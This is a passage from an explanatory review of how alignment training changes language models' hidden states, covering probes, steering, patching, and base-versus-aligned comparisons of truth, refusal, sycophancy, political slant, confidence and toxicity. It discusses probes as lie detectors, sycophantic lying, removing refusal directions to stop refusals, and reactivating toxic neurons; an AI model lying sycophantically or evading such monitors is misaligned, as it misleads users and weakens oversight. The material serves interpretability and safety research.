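# How alignment training changes a language model's hidden states, and what probes can detect in them

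## Hidden states, alignment training and probes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by predicting the next piece. Most current models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the piece, called its hidden state or activation. Researchers can record any hidden state, compare the states of two models on the same sentence, or overwrite a state and see how the output changes.

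Developers train such a model in two broad phases. They first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then train it further into an aligned model, which follows instructions, gives helpful answers and refuses harmful requests. Researchers ask what this further training changes in the hidden states. They also ask whether a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, can detect that a model is stating something false or acting against its users when the text gives no sign of it.

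### From tokens to a prediction

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the embedding. Each layer then adds to that list in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions: for each token it computes relevance weights over the text so far and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of the word "bank", where a nearby "river" supplies the context that separates a riverbank from a bank that handles payments. After attention comes the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. In words:

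new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the state at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

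The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers for a single token. Researchers therefore have to choose which layer and token position to study, and their results can depend on the choice.

Attention runs only backwards, so a token's state can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones. The last position alone has access to the whole input, and the prediction comes from there. The program rescales the final state h at that position and multiplies it by a matrix W, the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

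probabilities of the next token = softmax(W · norm(h))

The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a statement and then asks whether it is true, information about the statement can reach the answer only through the positions that come after the statement. So in experiments on truth, a probe on the statement's tokens and a probe on the last token of the prompt sample different stages of the computation.

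### From base model to aligned model

A base model continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which means all training after text prediction, turns the base model into one that answers "Paris".

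Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from example conversations and good answers. Developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Base models have little or no training on these tokens. An experimenter who compares a base model with its fine-tuned version must therefore either give both the same plain text or give each its usual format, and neither option is entirely fair.

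Preference optimisation comes next: training on which of two answers people prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern. Its developers trained a reward model to predict people's preferences, and then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to adjust the language model towards answers with a higher predicted reward. Lambert writes the quantity that such training maximises as, in effect,

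average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where the KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start, and a larger β holds them closer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Among its relatives, KTO needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, and ORPO merges the preference step with supervised fine-tuning. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. For cheap experiments, researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights (the numbers that fix what each layer computes) and trains a small addition to them.

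Alignment training recipes have grown. Lambert puts InstructGPT's first stage at about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples in its first stage, then about a million preference pairs, then a small round of reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one. "Aligned model" is therefore a loose label. When a released base model and its aligned version differ inside, the cause may be training in refusal, in mathematics or in tone. Intermediate checkpoints help to separate these causes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the fully open Olmo 3 family, which includes versions saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, all descended from one base model. The family also includes a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base.

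### Why the two models' states are comparable

Comparing the seventeenth number of a state in one model with the seventeenth number in another makes sense only if the two numbers play the same role, and there is no reason to expect this of unrelated models. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *ARO* (2026) gives the exact form of this symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling states. Two models could therefore give identical outputs even if the corresponding numbers in their states were very different. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of one architecture trained from different random starts differ by such a rotation.

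Post-training starts from a copy of the base model's weights and changes them in small steps. Before the first step, the two models have identical hidden states. Afterwards, the seventeenth number in a hidden state still feeds the same entries of the same matrices, though their values have changed slightly. The KL penalty also discourages drift, but it acts on output probabilities and does not directly limit the hidden states. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) checked the correspondence directly by searching for the best pairing of coordinates between the base and instruction-tuned versions of several small models, and found that every coordinate was paired with itself.

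That result covers reorderings and sign flips, but subtler changes may still occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, warns that the directions of some features can rotate during fine-tuning. Shared coordinates make a comparison meaningful, but researchers still have to measure whether a given property stays in the same place.

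### Directions and linear probes

A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to take the difference of means. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers instead of thousands, and two true statements give the states (2,1) and (3,1), while two false ones give (0,1) and (1,1). The average true state is (2.5,1) and the average false state is (0.5,1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2,0). The second number cancels because it is the same for every statement, so truth varies only along the first.

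To measure how far a state lies along a direction, researchers take the dot product of the two, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The true statements score 4 and 6, and the false ones score 0 and 2. Much of the research on probes relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts correspond to directions, from a weaker one, in which only some do. Researchers can also search for directions without labels, using methods such as sparse autoencoders and crosscoders.

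A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. It computes the score w · x + b, where x is the hidden state, w the direction and b a constant, and classifies x by whether the score is above zero. With w = (2,0) and b = −3, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, the true statements score 1 and 3 and the false ones −3 and −1. The difference of means is one way to obtain w. Another is logistic regression, which fits w and b together to labelled examples. Either way, the probe should be judged on examples that were not used to fit it.

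Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, whatever their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If the truth direction in an aligned model were (2,2), its cosine with the base model's (2,0) would be 4 / (2 × 2.83), or about 0.71. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance, even though the two vectors are still almost at right angles. Cosine similarity also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Researchers often rescale each coordinate by its typical spread before they fit a probe, and the spreads differ between models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*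 (2026) therefore divides both models' states by the base model's spreads, so that both directions are in one coordinate system.

### Scoring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example above, with true statements as the positive cases, both true statements outscore both false ones, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a false statement at (2.5,1), which scores 2, puts one of the six true-false pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC falls to 5/6, or 0.83. A value far below 0.5 means that the scores still carry information that separates the cases but rank them backwards.

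AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one, so its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, also matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a detector flags 16 of the lies and 49 of the 980 honest answers. Its false-positive rate is only 5 per cent, but about three quarters of its alarms are false. Plain accuracy is no help in judging it, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 98 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. It is 87.5 per cent for the detector in the example and 50 per cent for one that flags nothing.

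Further training can also make a probe's threshold unreliable without changing how the probe ranks answers. If training raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would flag many more honest answers.

### Information, geometry and use

Two models can differ internally in what information their hidden states contain, in the geometry that encodes it, or in how later layers use it. The four statements show how separate these differences are.

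If a second model gave all four statements the state (1,1), that layer would contain no information about which were true. If the second model's states were instead those of the first rotated by 90 degrees, the true statements would be at (−1,2) and (−1,3) and the false ones at (−1,0) and (−1,1). A new probe would separate them perfectly, but the old probe would give every statement the same score, −5, and the cosine between the two truth directions would be zero. The rotation would change the geometry without losing any information. Finally, suppose that both models had the same states at this layer, but that later layers turned the first number into the answer "true" or "false" in one model and ignored it in the other. Every probe at this layer would give the same results on both models, even though their answers would differ. Laubrock makes the same distinction between what a model represents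 and how it uses that to produce an answer.

A probe's accuracy can be evidence that a model's hidden states contain some information, but it does not show whether the model uses that information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limit to the procedure. Researchers freeze the trained model before training the probe on its states, so the probe's success does not depend on what the model goes on to compute. The property may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Even high accuracy does not prove that the states encode the property, because the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with it in the data set. A very flexible probe may also memorise its examples. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they assign labels at random and measure how well the probe fits them. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, since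 a linear probe can miss information that a more complex one would find.

To learn whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on its hidden states. In patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a version for true and false statements in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They run the model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They then repeat the false run with a single state taken from the true run, and measure how far the output moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". If it moves, that state carries information that later layers use. Patching also works between a base model and its aligned version, because their states have the same size and coordinates. A whole state holds much besides whether the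 statement is true, so a more specific test replaces only the part along the probe's direction.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state, or removes the direction. Adding (2,0) to the false statement at (1,1) gives (3,1), the state of a true statement. If the model's answer changes accordingly, the direction has a causal effect on it. Adding ten times as much would give (21,1), a state that no statement produces, so the model's behaviour there would be weak evidence about ordinary processing. Removing the direction subtracts the part of the state that lies along it, which moves all four statements to (0,1). If answers about truth then get worse, the model was relying on that part, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If they do not get worse, the test is inconclusive, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy of the information or another route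 through the network may preserve the behaviour.

A probe used as a lie detector needs the information it reads to be present in the hidden states, and to keep the same relation to the probe's score in the cases where it is applied. It doesn't need proof that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues accept probes for auditing and detection on these grounds, but they consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probe results.

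## Released base and aligned models compared

Many developers publish both a base model and the aligned model they trained from it, so the easiest way to study alignment training is to download both and compare their hidden states. Du and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested four properties (stored facts, truth, refusal and confidence), mostly on the base and official Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

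For each family, they added a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on a version of the open Tülu data. They call these models intermediate, but the Llama one is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model. Different developers trained the two from the same base, using different data.

### Stored facts

Du and colleagues looked for facts with causal tracing, which repeats their patching test on pairs of true and false statements, such as the ones about Paris and Seattle, at every layer and token position. After each patch they record

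log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

A high value means the state carries the information that makes the statement true. Averaging the values over many pairs gives a map with one cell for each layer and token position. Averaging works only if the words line up, so the researchers kept only statements with the same number of tokens in each slot. That left 25 to 487 pairs per data set for Llama.

In both base and aligned models, the high values were at the subject, the object and the last token. The maps of the Llama base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven data sets, and the lowest correlation between the base and SFT models was just under 0.98. The Mistral correlations were above 0.96 except for the SFT model on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78 per cent on false statements, which left little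 effect for tracing to detect.

These correlations somewhat overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues divided the range of values into 20 steps and set the lower half to zero, which removes any differences in weak effects. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps are good evidence that the main storage locations stay the same, but they reveal little about weaker effects.

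These facts might also have stayed the same because the alignment training data didn't include them. To check, the researchers extracted 100 facts from the Tülu data, made a false version of each, and traced the pairs. The maps for the base and aligned Llama models again correlated at about 0.997.

The two models may store different content in the same location, so Du and colleagues also patched states between them. When they copied states from the base model's true run into the aligned model's false run, the answer almost always moved towards "TRUE". Patching from the aligned model into the base model often failed. The base model does respond to patches from its own true runs, so the failure is not due to a general inability to answer. Du and colleagues conclude that the aligned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has developed new ones that the base model cannot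 use. They present these results as heat maps without a success rate, so "almost always" and "often" are the only measures of the asymmetry.

### Truth

To find a truth direction, they took the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements at the last token, in layer 12 of the Llama models and layer 13 of the Mistral models. The directions from the Llama base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarity. They then trained probes on five data sets, using hidden states from either the aligned model or the base model, and tested them on the aligned model's states for a sixth data set.

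On Llama Instruct, the probe trained on the base model scored within 4 percentage points of the probe trained on Instruct on every data set. For statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 95.9 per cent and the Instruct probe 94.7. On the base model, the base model's probe scored only 81.1 per cent for the same statements. The largest gap for Mistral was 4.7 points, in favour of the base model's probe. The base model's probe also did better in eight of the twelve Llama comparisons, so the gaps look more like noise than a loss from moving the probe between models.

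The base model's direction also steered Llama Instruct about as well as the model's own direction. Du and colleagues measured the change in the answer from adding a direction as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") averages −0.8 on false statements and steering raises it to 0.64, the rise is 1.44 out of a possible 1.8 (from −0.8 to 1), so the effect is 0.8. Effects on Llama Instruct ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with its own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's, and the two differed by at most 0.04 on each data set.

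For simple statements, the truth direction remains after alignment training. The six test sets contain sentences such as "The otter is a mammal" but not the negated statements that Du and colleagues used in their causal tracing, and negation affects the result.

Laubrock compared six base models with their aligned versions, partly on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe trained on the plain versions tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.18 and 0.16 (Laubrock reports an equivalent measure, d′). The probe's direction apparently tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes built in the same way scored about 0.69 and 0.98, so the direction learned from plain statements now tracked truth more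 closely. Testing only on plain statements would not reveal this change.

Probes trained on the negated statements themselves perfectly separated true from false in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, so the hidden states already contained this information. The base models' answers reflected it poorly, ranking true above false with an AUROC of about 0.71 in OLMo 2 and 0.27 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, both scored 0.99 or higher. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly.

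Alignment training can also make a model's representations of different kinds of falsehood less similar. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophantic lying, in which a model changes the answer it gave to a neutral question when a user who claims expertise prefers a different one. Probes were trained on ordinary true and false statements and tested on sycophantic answers from the same model. The AUROC was 0.74 in the Llama base models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed a similar drop.

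This result is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding. They tested whether one truth direction stays the same across models, whereas Ying and colleagues compared two directions within each model. The direction for plain facts can stay in place while the one for sycophantic answers moves away from it. Ying and colleagues' result is more worrying for lie detection, although 0.74 was not a strong score to begin with.

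The mechanism behind sycophancy also seems to predate alignment training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) of a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same multiple-choice questions. The heads that retrieve the answer had nearly the same effect in both models. The early heads that carry the user's stated opinion had a stronger effect after tuning. The ten strongest in the tuned model averaged 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. The slope of 1.33 across the early heads is a fairer estimate, and it still suggests that tuning amplified something the base model already had.

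### Refusal

Du and colleagues found the clearest change in refusal. For each model, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both aligned models. They then removed each direction while the model processed harmful requests, and added it while the model processed harmless ones. The table shows the share of requests refused, counting a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

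| Aligned model | Harmful, unmodified | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, unmodified | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
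| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Refusal in Llama Instruct and Gemma depends almost entirely on their own refusal directions and little on the base model's, which fits the main finding. Two other results do not fit. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 59 per cent when the same direction was added to the base model. In Qwen, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as much as removing Qwen's own direction. Du and colleagues list Qwen among the failed transfers, which seems inconsistent with this result.

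They suggest that the SFT model refuses more readily and that the DPO stage behind the Instruct model may have reduced this tendency. They cannot test this with their models, because the SFT and Instruct models also differ in their fine-tuning data. Although the two models were fine-tuned separately, removing the SFT model's direction from the Instruct model lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.98 to 0.36. The two aligned models therefore share a good part of what drives refusal, and the Instruct model shares much less of it with their common base.

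The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the interventions. The three Llama directions came from different token positions, which alone could make them dissimilar. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that steering along geometrically distinct refusal directions changed the refusal rate in much the same way, so low similarity doesn't rule out similar effects. For Gemma, however, Du and colleagues used the same layer and position in both models, and the base direction still failed.

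The position at which hidden states are read may also explain part of the contrast between truth and refusal. Du and colleagues read truth at the end of the statement and refusal at or near the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Laubrock tested probes for whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and found that they transferred between base and aligned models with little loss at the positions of the text but much more where the answer forms. If that holds for other properties, a truth direction taken from the end of the prompt might have changed more than the one Du and colleagues measured.

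Another, simpler reason why the base direction might not carry over is that the base model may have had very little refusal mechanism to transfer. The Llama base model refused 21 per cent of the harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17 per cent. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests, because the researchers constructed it to do so, but it has little effect on whether the base model refuses.

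### Recognising harm before alignment

An earlier study suggested that base models distinguish harmful requests from normal ones without acting on the difference. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two simple classifiers on the last token's state at every layer: a linear one and a network with a single layer of 100 neurons. They used base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At the embedding, before the first layer, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. Within a few layers they separated harmful from normal prompts with over 95 per cent accuracy, and did about as well on base models as on aligned ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, not from alignment.

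The study establishes only a weaker claim, that base models encode some difference between the harmful and normal prompts, and do so in their early layers. The harmful prompts came from three published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could succeed by recognising topic or writing style. The near-chance result at the embedding doesn't rule this out, although Zhou and colleagues cite it as evidence that their classifiers were not overfitting. The embedding of the last token contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, so a classifier could not detect differences in style there either.

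In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues examined what later layers do with that difference. They applied the unembedding to intermediate states, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which tokens each layer favoured. In Llama-2-7B-chat, layers 16 to 24 or so favoured words with a negative tone for harmful prompts and words with a positive tone for normal ones. The last layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. In the base model, both kinds of prompt produced the same formatting words, such as "answer". Across seven aligned models, those with more uniform middle-layer words tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but a correlation of −0.52 is weak evidence with so few models.

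Together with the refusal results, this suggests that alignment training connects a distinction the base model already makes to a new kind of output. But in the later study, removing the base model's harmfulness direction from Llama Instruct barely reduced its refusals. Removing it should have reduced them more if alignment had merely attached refusal to that direction.

The connection may also be much stronger in English than in other languages. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) took final-layer states for 5,000 toxic and non-toxic sentences per language and reduced them to the two directions along which they varied most. In Llama-2-7B, the share of this variation that lay between the toxic and non-toxic groups rose from 0.81 per cent before alignment to 61.2 per cent after it for English, a gain of about 60 points. The gains were 27 points for German, 20 for Hindi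 and 10 for Chinese. On a distance measure applied to all the model pairs, some showed less separation in Hindi after alignment. The 0.81 per cent figure does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a trained classifier can find small differences between states, while this method keeps only the largest. None of the three other languages is low-resource, so the comparison does not show how large the gap is for languages with little training data.

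### Partisan content

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applied a similar comparison to politics. The Llama 3.1 8B base model continued the prompt "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally. Tam asked whether alignment training had removed the partisan content from the hidden states or only from the output.

The study uses a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of the Instruct model, it separated Republicans from Democrats with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam used the probe's direction to score both models on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking steak. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253. The Instruct model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide.

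Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to represent each state as a sum of a few features. Over the 84 prompts, the base model activated 706 different features and the Instruct model 244. Tam had identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model. When Tam added two of them to the states of both models, the base model's text became slanted to match, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but compressed it and disconnected it from the output.

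Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model alone, which weakens the comparison. A direction that separates the parties in that model may not separate them in the base model, and Tam accepts that the base model's scores therefore have no established partisan meaning. The fall from 1.753 to 0.4 shows that the Instruct model's states vary less along this direction. It does not show that a partisan signal shrank, a question that a probe trained on the base model would have settled.

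A less political explanation for the narrower range is that the Instruct model was about to produce the same kind of reply each time, which may have made its states resemble one another. The base model continued each sentence, while the Instruct model usually restated it and began a structured overview. One feature, which responds to formal, itemised writing, contributed most to the Instruct model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts.

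The claim that the connection is cut is also too strong. Tam cites earlier work in which steering along the full partisan direction reversed the Instruct model's stance, so the model clearly contains partisan information that can still affect its output. It remains unproven that this information is the base model's structure in compressed form, and Tam tested only one pair of models.

### Confidence

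Aligned models tend to be overconfident, meaning the probabilities they assign to their answers are higher than the rate at which those answers are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models remained significantly worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat template, so differences in prompt format do not explain the overconfidence.

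Du and colleagues investigated whether alignment training changes the model's confidence by altering entropy neurons. These neurons, in the last MLP layer, add a large vector to the hidden state without favouring any particular token. The rescaling before the unembedding shrinks a longer state more, which reduces the differences between token scores and flattens the probabilities but leaves the ranking of tokens almost unchanged.

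Alignment training did not change the entropy neurons much. Du and colleagues picked the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model. The Llama-3.1 base and Instruct models shared eight of the ten, the base and SFT models shared all ten, and the other pairs shared eight or nine. The shared neurons also had nearly the same weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence, and they leave the cause to future work. However, their test compares the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons fire. The same neurons could receive different input in the aligned model and so flatten its probabilities less.

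A related quantity is the confidence that a model states in words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a direction in base models that separates high from low stated confidence, and added it to the hidden states of the matching Instruct models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated an average confidence of 87.8 per cent without steering, 11.4 with the strongest steering down and 95.8 with the strongest steering up. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average ranged from 38.6 to 98.6. Unlike the refusal direction in Llama and Gemma, this direction still has an effect after alignment.

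The result is less convincing because the intervention was so large. At the strongest setting, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical hidden state. At a third of that strength, stated confidence in these two Instruct models changed by less than five points either way. In the Llama base model, the same setting lowered stated confidence from 48.5 to 28.3 per cent on one set of questions. The direction is still present in the Instruct models, but it appears to have lost much of its effect at moderate strengths.

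### Causes that a released pair cannot separate

A released base model and its aligned version are separated by all of post-training. Tam notes that for Llama 3.1 this means several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, selection among sampled answers, and DPO. The change in the refusal direction could come from any of these steps.

The developers seldom publish enough to narrow this down. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), differences in refusal between official instruction-tuned models are hard to interpret because their data and training pipelines are undisclosed. Those differences are large. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one of the aligned models that Du and colleagues studied, complied with about 70 per cent of requests on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Du and colleagues did not test refusal in this model, and a null result might have reflected only its limited refusal training.

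Differences between base and aligned models may also come from the chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish from chat-formatted prompts, so the study used plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the aligned one. Du and colleagues' refusal tests used the official templates for the aligned models and a substitute template for the base models. Laubrock's main comparison uses the same plain prompt for both models.

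For three of the six families, Laubrock also had checkpoints from each training stage. OLMo 2's and Apertus's answers to negated statements improved at the supervised stage and changed little afterwards. Their answers about whether a human or an AI wrote a textbook summary got worse at the same stage. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception on short chat messages, where the decline came with DPO.

Knowing which training stage was responsible for a change doesn't show which examples in that stage were responsible. Laubrock searched the supervised training data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. This fits the finding that the model improved at judging truth and got worse at distinguishing human from AI text. However, it is a correlation across two tasks, and testing it requires training copies of one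 base model on data that differ only in the suspected examples.

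## Training experiments with different alignment methods

Researchers who train the models themselves can start several copies from the same weights and give each a different kind of training, so differences between the copies come from the training. However, these experiments are small, using models with at most 9 billion parameters and usually one short round of training on public data.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

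Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. They first looked for toxicity in the original model's MLP layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is a fixed vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream, and mᵢ is the neuron's activation, which depends on how well the current hidden state matches a second fixed vector, the neuron's key. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that separated toxic from non-toxic online comments with 94 per cent accuracy. They picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. When they applied the unembedding to these vectors, several gave high scores to swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's states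 lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic neurons' vectors were still there. These neurons activated less because small changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state away from their keys. Much of this shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons a small negative activation, so a change to their vectors enters the residual stream with its sign reversed, and these contributions add up across many neurons.

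Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's capacity to produce toxic text without removing it. To confirm this, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. They suggested that aligned models are easy to jailbreak because this capacity remains.

The reversal shows that reactivating toxic neurons can restore toxicity, but not that DPO worked mainly by making them less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that claim on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If Lee and colleagues' account were complete, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24 per cent of the effect in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, and only about 3 per cent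 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The rest came from small shifts in very many neurons. A neuron can reduce toxicity by adding less of a toxic vector or more of a vector that points the opposite way. Yang and colleagues sort these neurons into four groups, according to whether their vector is toxic or opposite and whether their activation is positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity in Llama from 0.496 to 0.278, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. In Mistral, patching did better than DPO. But the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction fell, which is 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons. Patching them keeps all the changes that helped and drops those that hurt, so it isn't surprising that patching can beat DPO.

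A second experiment is more convincing because it used nothing from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues adjusted 55 per cent of the neurons, raising a neuron's activation by 1 per cent if its vector pointed away from toxicity and lowering it by 1 per cent if the vector pointed towards it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the text matched Wikipedia continuations somewhat less closely. The effect doesn't depend on a small set of neurons, although Lee and colleagues were right that DPO changes the weights very little and leaves the toxic neurons in place.

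### Toxicity at every layer

Both studies use a probe on the last layer to define toxicity. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes at every layer of more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. The probes predict toxicity scores separately for the prompt and the model's reply, and the researchers measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

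The correlation for the prompt's toxicity peaked at 0.83, in the first third of the layers. Instruction-tuned models encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly than base models did, and the reply's toxicity less strongly, mainly in the upper layers. Models that generated less toxic text also retained more information about the prompt's toxicity during generation, with a correlation of −0.89 across models for toxic prompts. This fits a bypass, since these models could still recognise toxic text.

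Instruction-tuned models may appear to encode the reply's toxicity more weakly simply because nearly all their replies are mild, which leaves a probe less variation to predict. On toxic prompts, the most toxic of 25 sampled replies scored 0.62 on average for base models and 0.33 for instruction-tuned ones.

Waldis and colleagues also argue that recognising toxicity causes a model to avoid it. When they skipped one layer at a time in the OLMo base model, its output generally became more toxic, most of all when they skipped layer 7, where the prompt's toxicity is strongly encoded. But skipping a layer removes everything that layer computes, so this is only weak evidence that the toxicity information in particular matters.

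In their smaller test of DPO, the detoxified models lost a substantial amount of information in the upper layers, including information about unrelated properties such as input length. A targeted bypass should not have caused this loss.

### Six preference methods on three models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six ways to train on preferences: DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and GRPO. SimPO trains on pairs of answers like DPO, but without comparing the model to its starting version. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The researchers applied all six to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, using versions of UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers.

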